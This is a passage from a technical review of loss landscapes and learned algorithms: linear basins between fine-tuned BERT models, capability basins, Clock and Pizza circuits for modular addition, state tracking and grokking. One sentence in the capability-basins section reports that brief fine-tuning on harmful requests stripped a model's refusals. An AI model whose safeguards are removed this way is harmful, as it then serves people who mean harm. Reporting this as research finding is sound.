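These results seem to contradict Neyshabur and colleagues, who found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same weights. They tested chest X-rays and three sets of pictures from DomainNet, which includes photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They also extended the lines between models past the models themselves until they reached the edge of the basin. For the three DomainNet sets, the average error rate inside the basin was between 21% and 33%, and points typically differed from that average by about half a percentage point or less.

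The studies may disagree partly because Neyshabur and colleagues compared only two fine-tuned runs on each dataset. With clusters of 88 and 12, two models picked at random have a 21% chance of being in different clusters. If image models split in the same proportions, a study that tested one pair on each of four datasets would have a 38% chance of finding no barrier. With one outlier in 48, as on CoLA, that chance would be about 84%.

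The tasks may also differ. Juneja and colleagues suggest that an image classifier can succeed using only local textures and curves, while syntax depends on the whole sentence. They also point out that training an image network may be nearly convex early on, which would lead different runs to the same region of parameter space. Neither idea has been tested directly. It would help to know whether a hundred fine-tuned image models also split into clusters, and whether the clusters rely on different features.

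### Seeds and rules in models trained from scratch

Fine-tuned models get many of their abilities from pretraining. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) instead trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial fragment of English, with 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. They measured only behaviour, so their results are evidence about how a seed affects the rule a model learns, but not about where the models lie in parameter space.

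In one task, the model turns a statement into a question. "The dog does chase the cats that can't swim" becomes "Does the dog chase the cats that can't swim?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different results for "The dog that can't swim does bark", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Can't the dog that swim does bark?"

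The two rules give the same answer to every training question and different answers to every out-of-distribution question. A model that follows the linear rule scores 0% on the out-of-distribution questions, and one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

The models also had to copy statements, and the type of statement influenced which rule they adopted. When all the statements had a clause embedded in the middle, like the second example about the dog, models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When none did, the model did not learn that rule with any of the 50 seeds.

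Qin and colleagues then mixed the two types in five different proportions. Every model did well on ordinary questions, but mixed data made the out-of-distribution scores depend heavily on the seed. They measured how steady each run was by averaging the change in its out-of-distribution accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The steady runs all ended at 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. With some mixtures, such as one in which 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, steady runs from different seeds ended at opposite extremes. In other runs, accuracy kept swinging up and down, and this happened more often when the data were mixed.

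The variety of sentence structures also affected the results. With fewer than 5 distinct structures among the embedded statements, runs were stable, but they applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. Between 5 and 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The steady runs resemble the BERT models in the middle of a cluster, since each keeps to one rule. In the unstable runs, behaviour on unfamiliar questions changed back and forth while training loss stayed steady, so a single run passed through networks that behave quite differently. That would be surprising if high loss surrounded each rule on all sides. But Qin and colleagues did not measure the loss on the lines between checkpoints, so some of these networks could still be in different linear basins. An intermediate score might also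 come from a network that contains both rules, with the balance between them shifting during training.

### Capability basins

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" in another sense. They add random noise to all the weights of one trained model and test whether it can still do its tasks. A capability basin is the region around the model in which its score on a benchmark hardly changes.

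They tested three models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general score at 0.76 until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight. The programming score declined more gradually, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

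In a comparison of six Qwen2.5 models, larger ones had wider and more distinct basins, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had no clear basin. The flat floor also depends on the scoring method. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so small changes in the model's confidence don't affect the score. When the measure is instead the probability that a model assigns to the correct text, the landscape is smooth, with no flat floor. Chen and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the flat floor, because within the basin a model often words its response differently and still reaches the right answer.

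A capability basin is a property of one model, whereas a linear basin is a relation between models. A wide capability basin around each of two models doesn't show that the line between them is free of barriers, because random noise moves the weights very little in any one direction. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss depends on only one of them. Random noise of length 1 changes that weight by about 0.001, while a step of the same length along that weight changes it by 1.

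Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. When they searched for the most harmful direction instead of a random one, even the smallest step they tried destroyed every capability. Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Moving Qwen2.5-7B towards a version fine-tuned on data like its original training set was about as harmless as adding random noise, but moving it towards one fine-tuned on other data did damage sooner. Ten steps of training on harmful requests removed its refusals and left its other capabilities intact.

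They also prove a limit on how much fine-tuning in any direction can lower a model's score, when that score is averaged over random noise added to the weights. The limit is very loose. With noise of 0.003 and an initial average score of 0.9, the guaranteed average falls to 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the weights a total distance of about 0.004, whereas the noise itself moves seven billion weights a distance of about 250.

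A model's capability basin also doesn't show which rule the model follows. The 100 BERT models all answer about 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, so a benchmark score on those pairs can't be used to distinguish a model that ignores word order from one that takes some account of it. Each model could have a wide capability basin for MNLI and still be separated from the others by a barrier.

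## Small networks whose algorithms have been reverse-engineered

The comparisons of BERT models show where two groups of networks diverge, but not which steps either group carries out. For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out the steps a network uses. The best-studied task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

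There are only p² possible inputs (a, b), and a well-trained network answers all of them correctly. Two such networks therefore give the same answers, and both must depend on a and b. Neither out-of-distribution tests nor tests of which input features a network uses can distinguish them, so any difference in algorithm must be in their internal computation.

### Adding angles: the Clock algorithm

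Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer in 2023 and found that it solves modular addition by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. Represent each number as a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's frequency.
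2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates: cos(wa + wb) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb, and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa·cos wb + cos wa·sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct one.

Take 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, with k = 1. The number 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The formulas in step 2 give (0.866, 0.5), which is at 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

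Step 2 multiplies one input by another, which ReLU neurons cannot do directly. A transformer's attention mechanism can, because it multiplies information from the input by weights that also depend on the input.

### Averaging points: the Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, and in some networks they replaced the attention weights with constants so that the attention layer could only add. The networks with constant attention still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but they used a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm.

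It starts by averaging the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The table shows three pairs that add up to 1 on the 12-hour clock.

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
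| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of the same line. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, that is, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the |x| network.

If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version of the procedure computes

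|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

which are roughly the coordinates of a point at twice the midpoint's angle. For 5 and 8, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.18) and the result is (0.50, 0.26), at an angle of 27°. The nearest number on the clock is 1, at 30°. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation.

The resulting score for each answer c is about |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. This makes the algorithm less reliable when the midpoint is near the centre. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, for example, both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With an odd p such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still prone to error.

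### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures based on these differences. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to a's representation and b's. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two representations, so the gradients should be identical. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

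Distance irrelevance is

(average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread of that score over all pairs)

where "spread" means the standard deviation. Under the Pizza formula, a − b fixes the score of the correct answer, so with a single circle the ratio would be zero. It is close to 1 if a − b makes little difference.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
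|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the predictions of the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores in earlier sections, because it tests a specific formula for what the network computes.

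To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α, which mixes ordinary attention (α = 1) with constant attention (α = 0). Low rates gave mostly Pizza networks and high rates mostly Clock networks, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. The researchers suggest this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since attention weights remain single numbers.

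They report that small changes in initialisation can also change the algorithm. But in the main experiments they drew a new attention rate, and often a new width, for each run, so the results don't show how often changing the seed alone changes the algorithm.

Most of the trained networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly represented the numbers on clean circles. The share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work.

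### Several algorithms in one network

The constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely used several circles at once. Its three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others, so the other circles can compensate for errors on that one.

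Each main circle also had a companion, on which the numbers were spaced twice as far apart. On the 12-hour clock, the companion circle puts both 1 and 7 at 60°, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. The network scores each answer by how close its position on the main circle is to the direction opposite this midpoint. That direction is 240°, the position of 8, which is the correct answer for 1 + 7. The same method gives 10 for 2 + 8.

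The companion works best where the main circle fails. It also follows a different procedure, since it takes no absolute value. For pairs such as 0 and 1, it points to the wrong answer, so the main circle has to outweigh it. The companions had little influence on the trained network's predictions.

A network might also run the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others. Zhong and colleagues found that their measures changed continuously with the attention rate, and they infer from this that such hybrids exist. The direct evidence is for several versions of Pizza in one network, but later papers sometimes treat Clock-Pizza hybrids as an established finding.

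### A single abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

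The networks do something similar with less precise clues. For the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 from the network above, the table gives the scores of the correct answer and of an answer that is 7 too high, using the Clock score for simplicity.

| | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Too high by 7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

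Frequency 17 gives nearly the same score to answers that are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. It therefore only narrows the answer down to a set of numbers spaced 7 apart, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The other frequencies narrow it down to different sets, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, ten randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other answer by more than half the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times as large, 21 frequencies give the same guarantee.

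The experiments support the main assumption behind this account. In networks with one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves, and accuracy usually stayed at 100%. First-layer neurons needed only a wave in a plus a wave in b, while later layers in transformers also needed waves in a + b. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

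McCracken and colleagues claim that the Clock and Pizza circuits share a strategy, but not that the circuits are the same. They compare the strategy to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement with different data structures. They and Zhong and colleagues can both be right, because McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues use it for the computation on each circle.

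### A stronger claim, and what remains of the difference

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two kinds of transformer differ in any important way. They group the first-layer neurons by frequency and study the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs (a, b).

If every neuron in a group treats a and b alike, the shape is provably a flat disc, the one the Pizza midpoints fill. If the neurons treat a and b independently, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. The Clock representation cannot occur under these assumptions.

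They then examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both had discs, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. Over hundreds of further networks, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs for networks with constant and ordinary attention differed by only 0.03 on a scale where zero means identical. A network without attention that receives a and b through separate weights learns a torus, and its distribution differed from each of the other two by 0.17 to 0.20.

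This is good evidence that the first layer after attention receives much the same information in both kinds of transformer, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. The paper's appendix reports a gap of 0.78 between the two kinds on gradient symmetricity, which its table labels a very strong difference, and a gap of 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to waves in a + b, which is part of what the Clock algorithm requires. They attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The two kinds of network seem to differ in degree and overlap a good deal, and the original names suggest a cleaner division than the later measurements support.

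Papers from 2026 have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence for multiple solutions and also cites the unified account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

### Counting algorithms

A finer description can also reveal differences not covered in any of these papers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, meaning the optimiser and the way it receives its gradients. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same wave-based computation, but the number of neurons involved varied widely. With standard Adam, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its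 256 neurons. With gradients rescaled to be the same size for every neuron, it used about 254.

They count this as one algorithm in circuits of different sizes. Someone interested in what happens when neurons fail might count differently, since the more spread-out circuits better tolerated the deletion of random neurons.

| What must match for two networks to share an algorithm | Number of algorithms |
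|---|---|
| Answers on all inputs | One |
| Strategy of the whole network (McCracken and colleagues) | One |
| Shape of the first-layer representation (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | One family, with a disc and a torus as its two forms |
| Formula for the scores on each circle (Zhong and colleagues) | At least two, plus the solutions without circles |
| Number of neurons taking part (Sager and colleagues) | A continuous range |

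The choice of row affects whether modular addition can test the link between algorithms and basins. If all the networks share one algorithm, comparing them cannot show whether different algorithms are separated. If the algorithms form a continuous range, it is unclear where one basin should end and the next begin.

Sager and colleagues provide some evidence on the last row. They copied a trained network with a concentrated circuit and continued training the copy with the rule that spreads circuits out. They also did the reverse with a spread-out circuit. Each circuit changed towards the other type, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. This suggests that networks with circuits of different sizes lie in one connected region, although the researchers tracked accuracy during training and did not measure the loss between the networks.

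### Two ways of tracking permutations

The difference between algorithms is clearer in a second task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. They found two procedures for doing this.

In the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements first, then combines the results. Suppose the objects start as ABC and the instructions are: swap the first two, move the first to the end, swap the last two, move the first to the end. Together, the first two instructions swap the last two objects, and the other two instructions swap the first and third. Applying these combined steps turns ABC into ACB and then BCA. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements combined, so seven layers are enough for 100.

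The parity-associative algorithm first uses parity to rule out half the possible orders. A rearrangement's parity is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. In the example, the four instructions are odd, even, odd and even, so the total is even. That leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB out of six possible orders. The model computes the parity in its early layers and then uses an associative procedure to choose among the remaining orders.

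Li and colleagues separated the two procedures in several ways:

- **Probes.** They trained simple linear classifiers to read the parity from each layer. In parity-associative models this worked from fairly early layers onwards. In associative models it worked only at the final layer or not at all.
- **Activation patching.** They changed the first instruction, ran the model, and then restored the original internal values at one layer for all positions up to a chosen point. If the original answer returns, the restored values still matter at that layer. In associative models, the stretch that they had to restore roughly doubled from layer to layer. In parity-associative models, there was also a large zone where restoring the values recovered everything about the answer except its parity.
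- **Attention.** Some early attention heads in parity-associative models focused on the odd instructions. No such heads appeared in associative models.

Models with the associative pattern on either the probing or the patching test always had it on the other. This agreement matters because probes show only that information is present, while patching shows that the model uses it. Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary signs of each algorithm but do not prove that a model follows it exactly.

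The associative and parity-associative procedures lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, unlike Clock and Pizza. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the parity remained correct at lengths where the full answer had started to fail.

Architecture and initialisation had the largest effect on which algorithm a model learned, and size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms.

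Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models trained from scratch all learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next item in sequences with statistical regularities. Training on parity first led to the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models, which would usually have learned the associative one. Training on random sequences first had no effect. In these later experiments, they classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, which is quicker but less direct than probing and patching.

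### Barriers between known algorithms

No published study appears to have measured a loss barrier, or searched for a low-loss path, between trained networks whose algorithms differ and have been identified in this much detail.

The closest result is in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), which applies Tian and colleagues' layer-wise search to independently trained networks that have stopped memorising and learned addition modulo 97. On the path between two of these networks, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%. Ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all such solutions form one connected region.

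These networks shared an architecture and a training recipe, so they may all have used the same algorithm on each circle. Their frequencies probably differed, since networks trained on related tasks learn different features from run to run. If so, low-loss paths can at least connect networks that use different frequencies. The paths were not straight, so the result doesn't show whether the networks were in different linear basins.

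An older paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), interpolates linearly between two networks that use the same known algorithm. One network was trained, and the other's weights were set by hand to carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt. The two sets of weights first had to be rescaled to match. In some cases this simple rescaling failed for certain seeds, so a failed interpolation would not have shown that the networks used different algorithms.

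Clock and Pizza networks are harder to compare because the clearest examples of each have different attention rates, and the attention rate α is part of the architecture, not a weight. The same weights give different outputs at α = 0 and α = 1, so the two networks lie on different loss surfaces. A path that varies α along with the weights would connect them, but any rise in loss along it could come from the change in architecture.

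One could instead rewrite the Pizza network for ordinary attention. If the weights that determine where attention goes are all zero, ordinary attention gives each of the m available positions a weight of 1/m, whereas constant attention gives each a weight of 1. Multiplying the layer's output by m corrects for this, so the rewritten network computes exactly what the original did. But training with ordinary attention might never produce such a network, so a loss barrier between it and another network would be poor evidence about the solutions that training finds.

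Networks that use the same algorithm can also differ in their frequencies. A network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives different scores to wrong answers than one with 5, 20 and 31, so no reordering or rotation of the neurons can turn one into the other. Two Clock networks might therefore have a barrier between them even though they share an algorithm, so a useful test would need such pairs as a control.

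One could get better pairs by training many networks with the same α and width, near the attention rate where Pizza gives way to Clock, and comparing those that learn different algorithms. The state-tracking models are even more promising, because some pairs share an architecture and initial weights and differ only in data order. Earlier results don't predict whether such pairs would share a basin, since fine-tuned image models usually did, while fine-tuned BERT models formed clusters that partly matched the rules they had learned.

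### Parallel algorithms and shared basins

A network that runs several algorithms is a problem for the idea that each algorithm has its own basin. Suppose one network contains both a Clock circuit and a Pizza circuit, and each circuit alone gives every correct answer the highest score. Shifting output weight from one circuit to the other then traces a straight line without a barrier, as with the shape and colour classifiers, so two different algorithms share a linear basin. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise cautions that a missing barrier does not guarantee a shared mechanism.

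Experiments only partly support this argument. Training can produce networks with parallel circuits, but those that Zhong and colleagues found were versions of Pizza. One circle alone got only a third of the sums right, so moving all of a network's output weight to a single circle would greatly increase the loss. Weight decay also tends to remove circuits that contribute little, so a trained Clock network may not contain a spare Pizza circuit to switch to.

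## Grokking as a passage from one algorithm to another

Networks trained on modular addition often memorise their training examples first and learn a general method later, so test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has reached 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Since the training loss is already low before the jump, a single training run might trace a low-loss path from one algorithm to another.

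In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) gives an example with two weights. The model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its one training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from (−1, 1), training soon reaches about (0, 2), a model that ignores the first number and doubles the second, so its answer to 3 + 1 is 2. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to about (1, 1), the smallest pair that still fits, and the model can now add, so its answer to 3 + 1 becomes 4.

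The second stage follows a straight line, and with a weight decay of 0.01 the training loss stays near 0.0001 along its whole length. So the model changes from one mechanism to another without leaving its linear basin. For a real network, one has to measure both the loss and the change of algorithm.

### Following a circuit as it grows

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, made these measurements for a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,830 examples, using all of them at every step. The trained network used five frequencies in the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on circles.

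Knowing these frequencies, they could go back to earlier stages of training and test how much the network already depended on them. They used two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the outputs keep only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It shows how well the general circuit would do alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the outputs lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It shows how well the network could do by memorisation alone.

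The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Falls sharply |

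The middle row covers 8,000 epochs in which the network's answers hardly changed, on the training examples or on new ones. But over that period, removing the key frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples, so it was coming to rely on the general circuit for sums it had already memorised.

A simplified model shows how test accuracy can jump even though the circuit grows gradually. Suppose that on a training example, the memorised part of a network adds m to the score of the correct answer and the general part adds g. On a test example, the general part still adds g to the correct answer, but the memorised part adds m to one wrong answer. All other scores are zero. The table shows what happens as m falls and g rises, with m + g fixed at 20.

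| m | g | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 4.73 | Wrong |
| 15 | 5 | 0.0000002 | 0.00003 | 0.56 | Wrong |
| 11 | 9 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 | 0.014 | Wrong |
| 9 | 11 | 0.0000002 | 0.014 | 0.002 | Right |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0000002 | 0.56 | 0.00003 | Right |
| 0 | 20 | 0.0000002 | 4.73 | 0.0000002 | Right |

Both g and m change steadily, but the test answer changes only once, when g overtakes m. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives a similar account of the real network, in which noise from the memorised solution hides the general one until cleanup. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting everything except the key frequencies partway through training, which made the network more accurate.

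Weight decay seems to drive the change. The general circuit can fit the data with smaller weights than memorisation can, so weight decay favours it once both fit. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other regularisation it did not happen. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a theory of how the two circuits compete, although it can measure their strengths only indirectly, through the scores each gives to the correct answer.

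Four more runs from different seeds went through the same phases, with three or four key frequencies each instead of five, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

### How high does the training loss rise?

The run is a low-loss path only if the training loss stays low throughout. Musat's work gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Gradient descent with weight decay minimises L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where λ is the strength of the weight decay and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With infinitely small steps, this total can never increase. If a run starts from a solution with zero loss, then at any later time t

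L(θ(t)) ≤ λ·(‖θ(0)‖² − ‖θ(t)‖²)

The loss can therefore rise by no more than the weight-decay penalty falls, and this limit goes to zero as λ does. Musat also proves that, near the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss has almost no component along the set, so the loss gradient keeps the network close to the set while weight decay moves it along the set. In small two-layer networks trained on modular addition, the updates matched the predicted direction best during the grokking stage.

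Nanda and colleagues' run does not meet these conditions. They used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with a high weight decay of 1. So the question has to be settled by measurement. They describe the training loss as flat during circuit formation, when the network comes to rely more on the general circuit, but they give no value for the loss in their account of the cleanup phase.

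*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* describes a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97 with dropout but no weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% at around epoch 1,000, when the training loss was about 0.002. By the time validation accuracy approached 99%, the training loss had fallen to about 0.0002. A network that labels every training example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so minimizing the loss can keep changing the weights.

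The loss spiked repeatedly as it fell. The paper reports where the spikes occur but not how high they are. It plots the loss on a logarithmic scale to make them visible, which suggests that they are small compared with the loss at the start of training. A spike also doesn't prove that a barrier exists, because the optimiser may have taken a step that raised the loss when another path would have avoided the increase.

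In both cases, the overall trend in training loss was flat or downward while the network changed its method. This is good evidence that memorising and general solutions can lie in one connected region. Proving this for a strict loss threshold would require knowing the highest loss at any point in the run. We also can't infer that the two solutions share a linear basin, because the run's path through parameter space need not be straight.

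### Does the visible basin belong to one algorithm?

The progress measures show that the network contains both a memorising algorithm and a general one for thousands of epochs during grokking, and that it builds the general one while the memorising one still determines its answers. This is evidence against a common picture of grokking, in which the network first falls into the basin of the memorising algorithm, then moves around the bottom until it finds a way into the basin of the general one.

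This leads to a more general argument that the basins visible in a loss landscape don't correspond to distinct algorithms. The loss can be pictured as the sum of two landscapes, one for memorisation and one for the general algorithm, each showing how the loss depends on how well the network carries out that algorithm. Near a memorising network, nearly all the visible shape comes from memorisation. The gradient can still have a small component that improves the general circuit, and in a space with many dimensions the network can descend in both directions at once. A plot of the loss would then show the network settling into the memorising basin, but would not show the general algorithm forming in the same network.

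Nanda and colleagues report that the network did not use its final frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs, while it memorised its examples. Their results therefore don't support the stronger claim, sometimes made, that both algorithms grow from the start of training. The argument still holds without that claim, because the two algorithms coexisted for most of the run.

### Basins defined by shared computation

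One can reply that this uses the wrong definition of a basin. On a stricter definition, two points belong to the same basin only if they carry out the same internal computation, so that symmetries of the network turn one into the other. Having the same outputs on the training data is not enough. On this definition, a network that is half memorisation and half Clock algorithm implements a third algorithm and has its own basin.

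On this view, the low-loss set is mostly connected, with some parts broad and others narrow. Each time the network gains or loses a piece of circuitry, it enters another basin. It would pass through dozens of basins or more between the end of memorisation and the end of grokking, and settle in the broadest.

Dozens of separate steps could still produce the smooth curves of the progress measures, because many small changes can add up to a smooth curve. Counting the basins is a harder problem. In the simplified model, the network with m = 15 and g = 5 computes its scores slightly differently from the one with m = 14.9 and g = 5.1. If only identical computations share a basin, there are infinitely many basins along this path. To get dozens, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a new piece of circuitry.

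### The local learning coefficient

The reply also needs a way to say that one part of a low-loss region is broader than another. Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which different weights can give the same function, provides the local learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby good solutions shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

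V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is now the local learning coefficient, not the weight decay. For one weight with loss w², the good weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If d weights all matter in this way, λ = d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat lower the coefficient, so a low value means a more degenerate solution, one with more freedom to change its weights at little cost.

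On the hyperbola aw = 1, one direction is steep and the other is flat, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. This includes (1, 1) and (1/4, 4), although the second is eight times as sharp as the first. Dinh and colleagues' objection to ordinary measures of sharpness therefore does not apply to λ.

A single connected region can contain solutions with different values of λ. The loss x²·y⁴, for example, is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 where x = 0 and 1/4 where y = 0. Making ε 10,000 times smaller therefore shrinks the volume of good solutions near a point by a factor of 100 on the line x = 0, but only by a factor of 10 on the line y = 0. The two lines cross at the origin, so no barrier separates them, but the line y = 0 is more degenerate.

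In a Bayesian model with n training examples, if two solutions have the same loss but one has a coefficient lower by 1, that solution has about n times as much probability around it. Bayesian learning therefore favours the broader parts of the canyon. Gradient descent is not Bayesian and may not follow these odds.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the coefficient during grokking, using only training data. They trained networks on addition modulo 53, with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, each squaring its input. On average over 100 seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and validation accuracy climbed. After generalisation, the coefficient kept falling while the total curvature started to rise, so the two measure different things.

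This fits the idea that grokking moves a network to a more degenerate part of the low-loss region. Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, but these don't predict the fall. For the network above, the formula gives at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for the general one. These values are hard to compare, because the first formula treats the first-layer weights as fixed, and the second value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer neurons. The measured fall is therefore better evidence than the formulas. The published curves are averages over 100 runs, which would hide any steps between separate basins in a single run.

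The coefficient can't identify a model's algorithm, because two solutions with the same coefficient may use quite different ones. In Musat's model, every point on the line from (0, 2) to (1, 1) has a coefficient of 1/2, yet the model at (0, 2) ignores the first number and the model at (1, 1) adds the two numbers. A difference in coefficient does show that two solutions differ in their local geometry.

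### Words and facts in the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about the word "basin". Both sides can accept every measurement that Nanda and colleagues made. As its algorithm changes, the run probably stays in one basin if a basin is a connected region of low loss, but it crosses many if a basin is a set of points with the same internal computation. The second definition makes basins correspond to algorithms, so the correspondence can't be a discovery about loss landscapes, and it doesn't imply that there are barriers between the basins.

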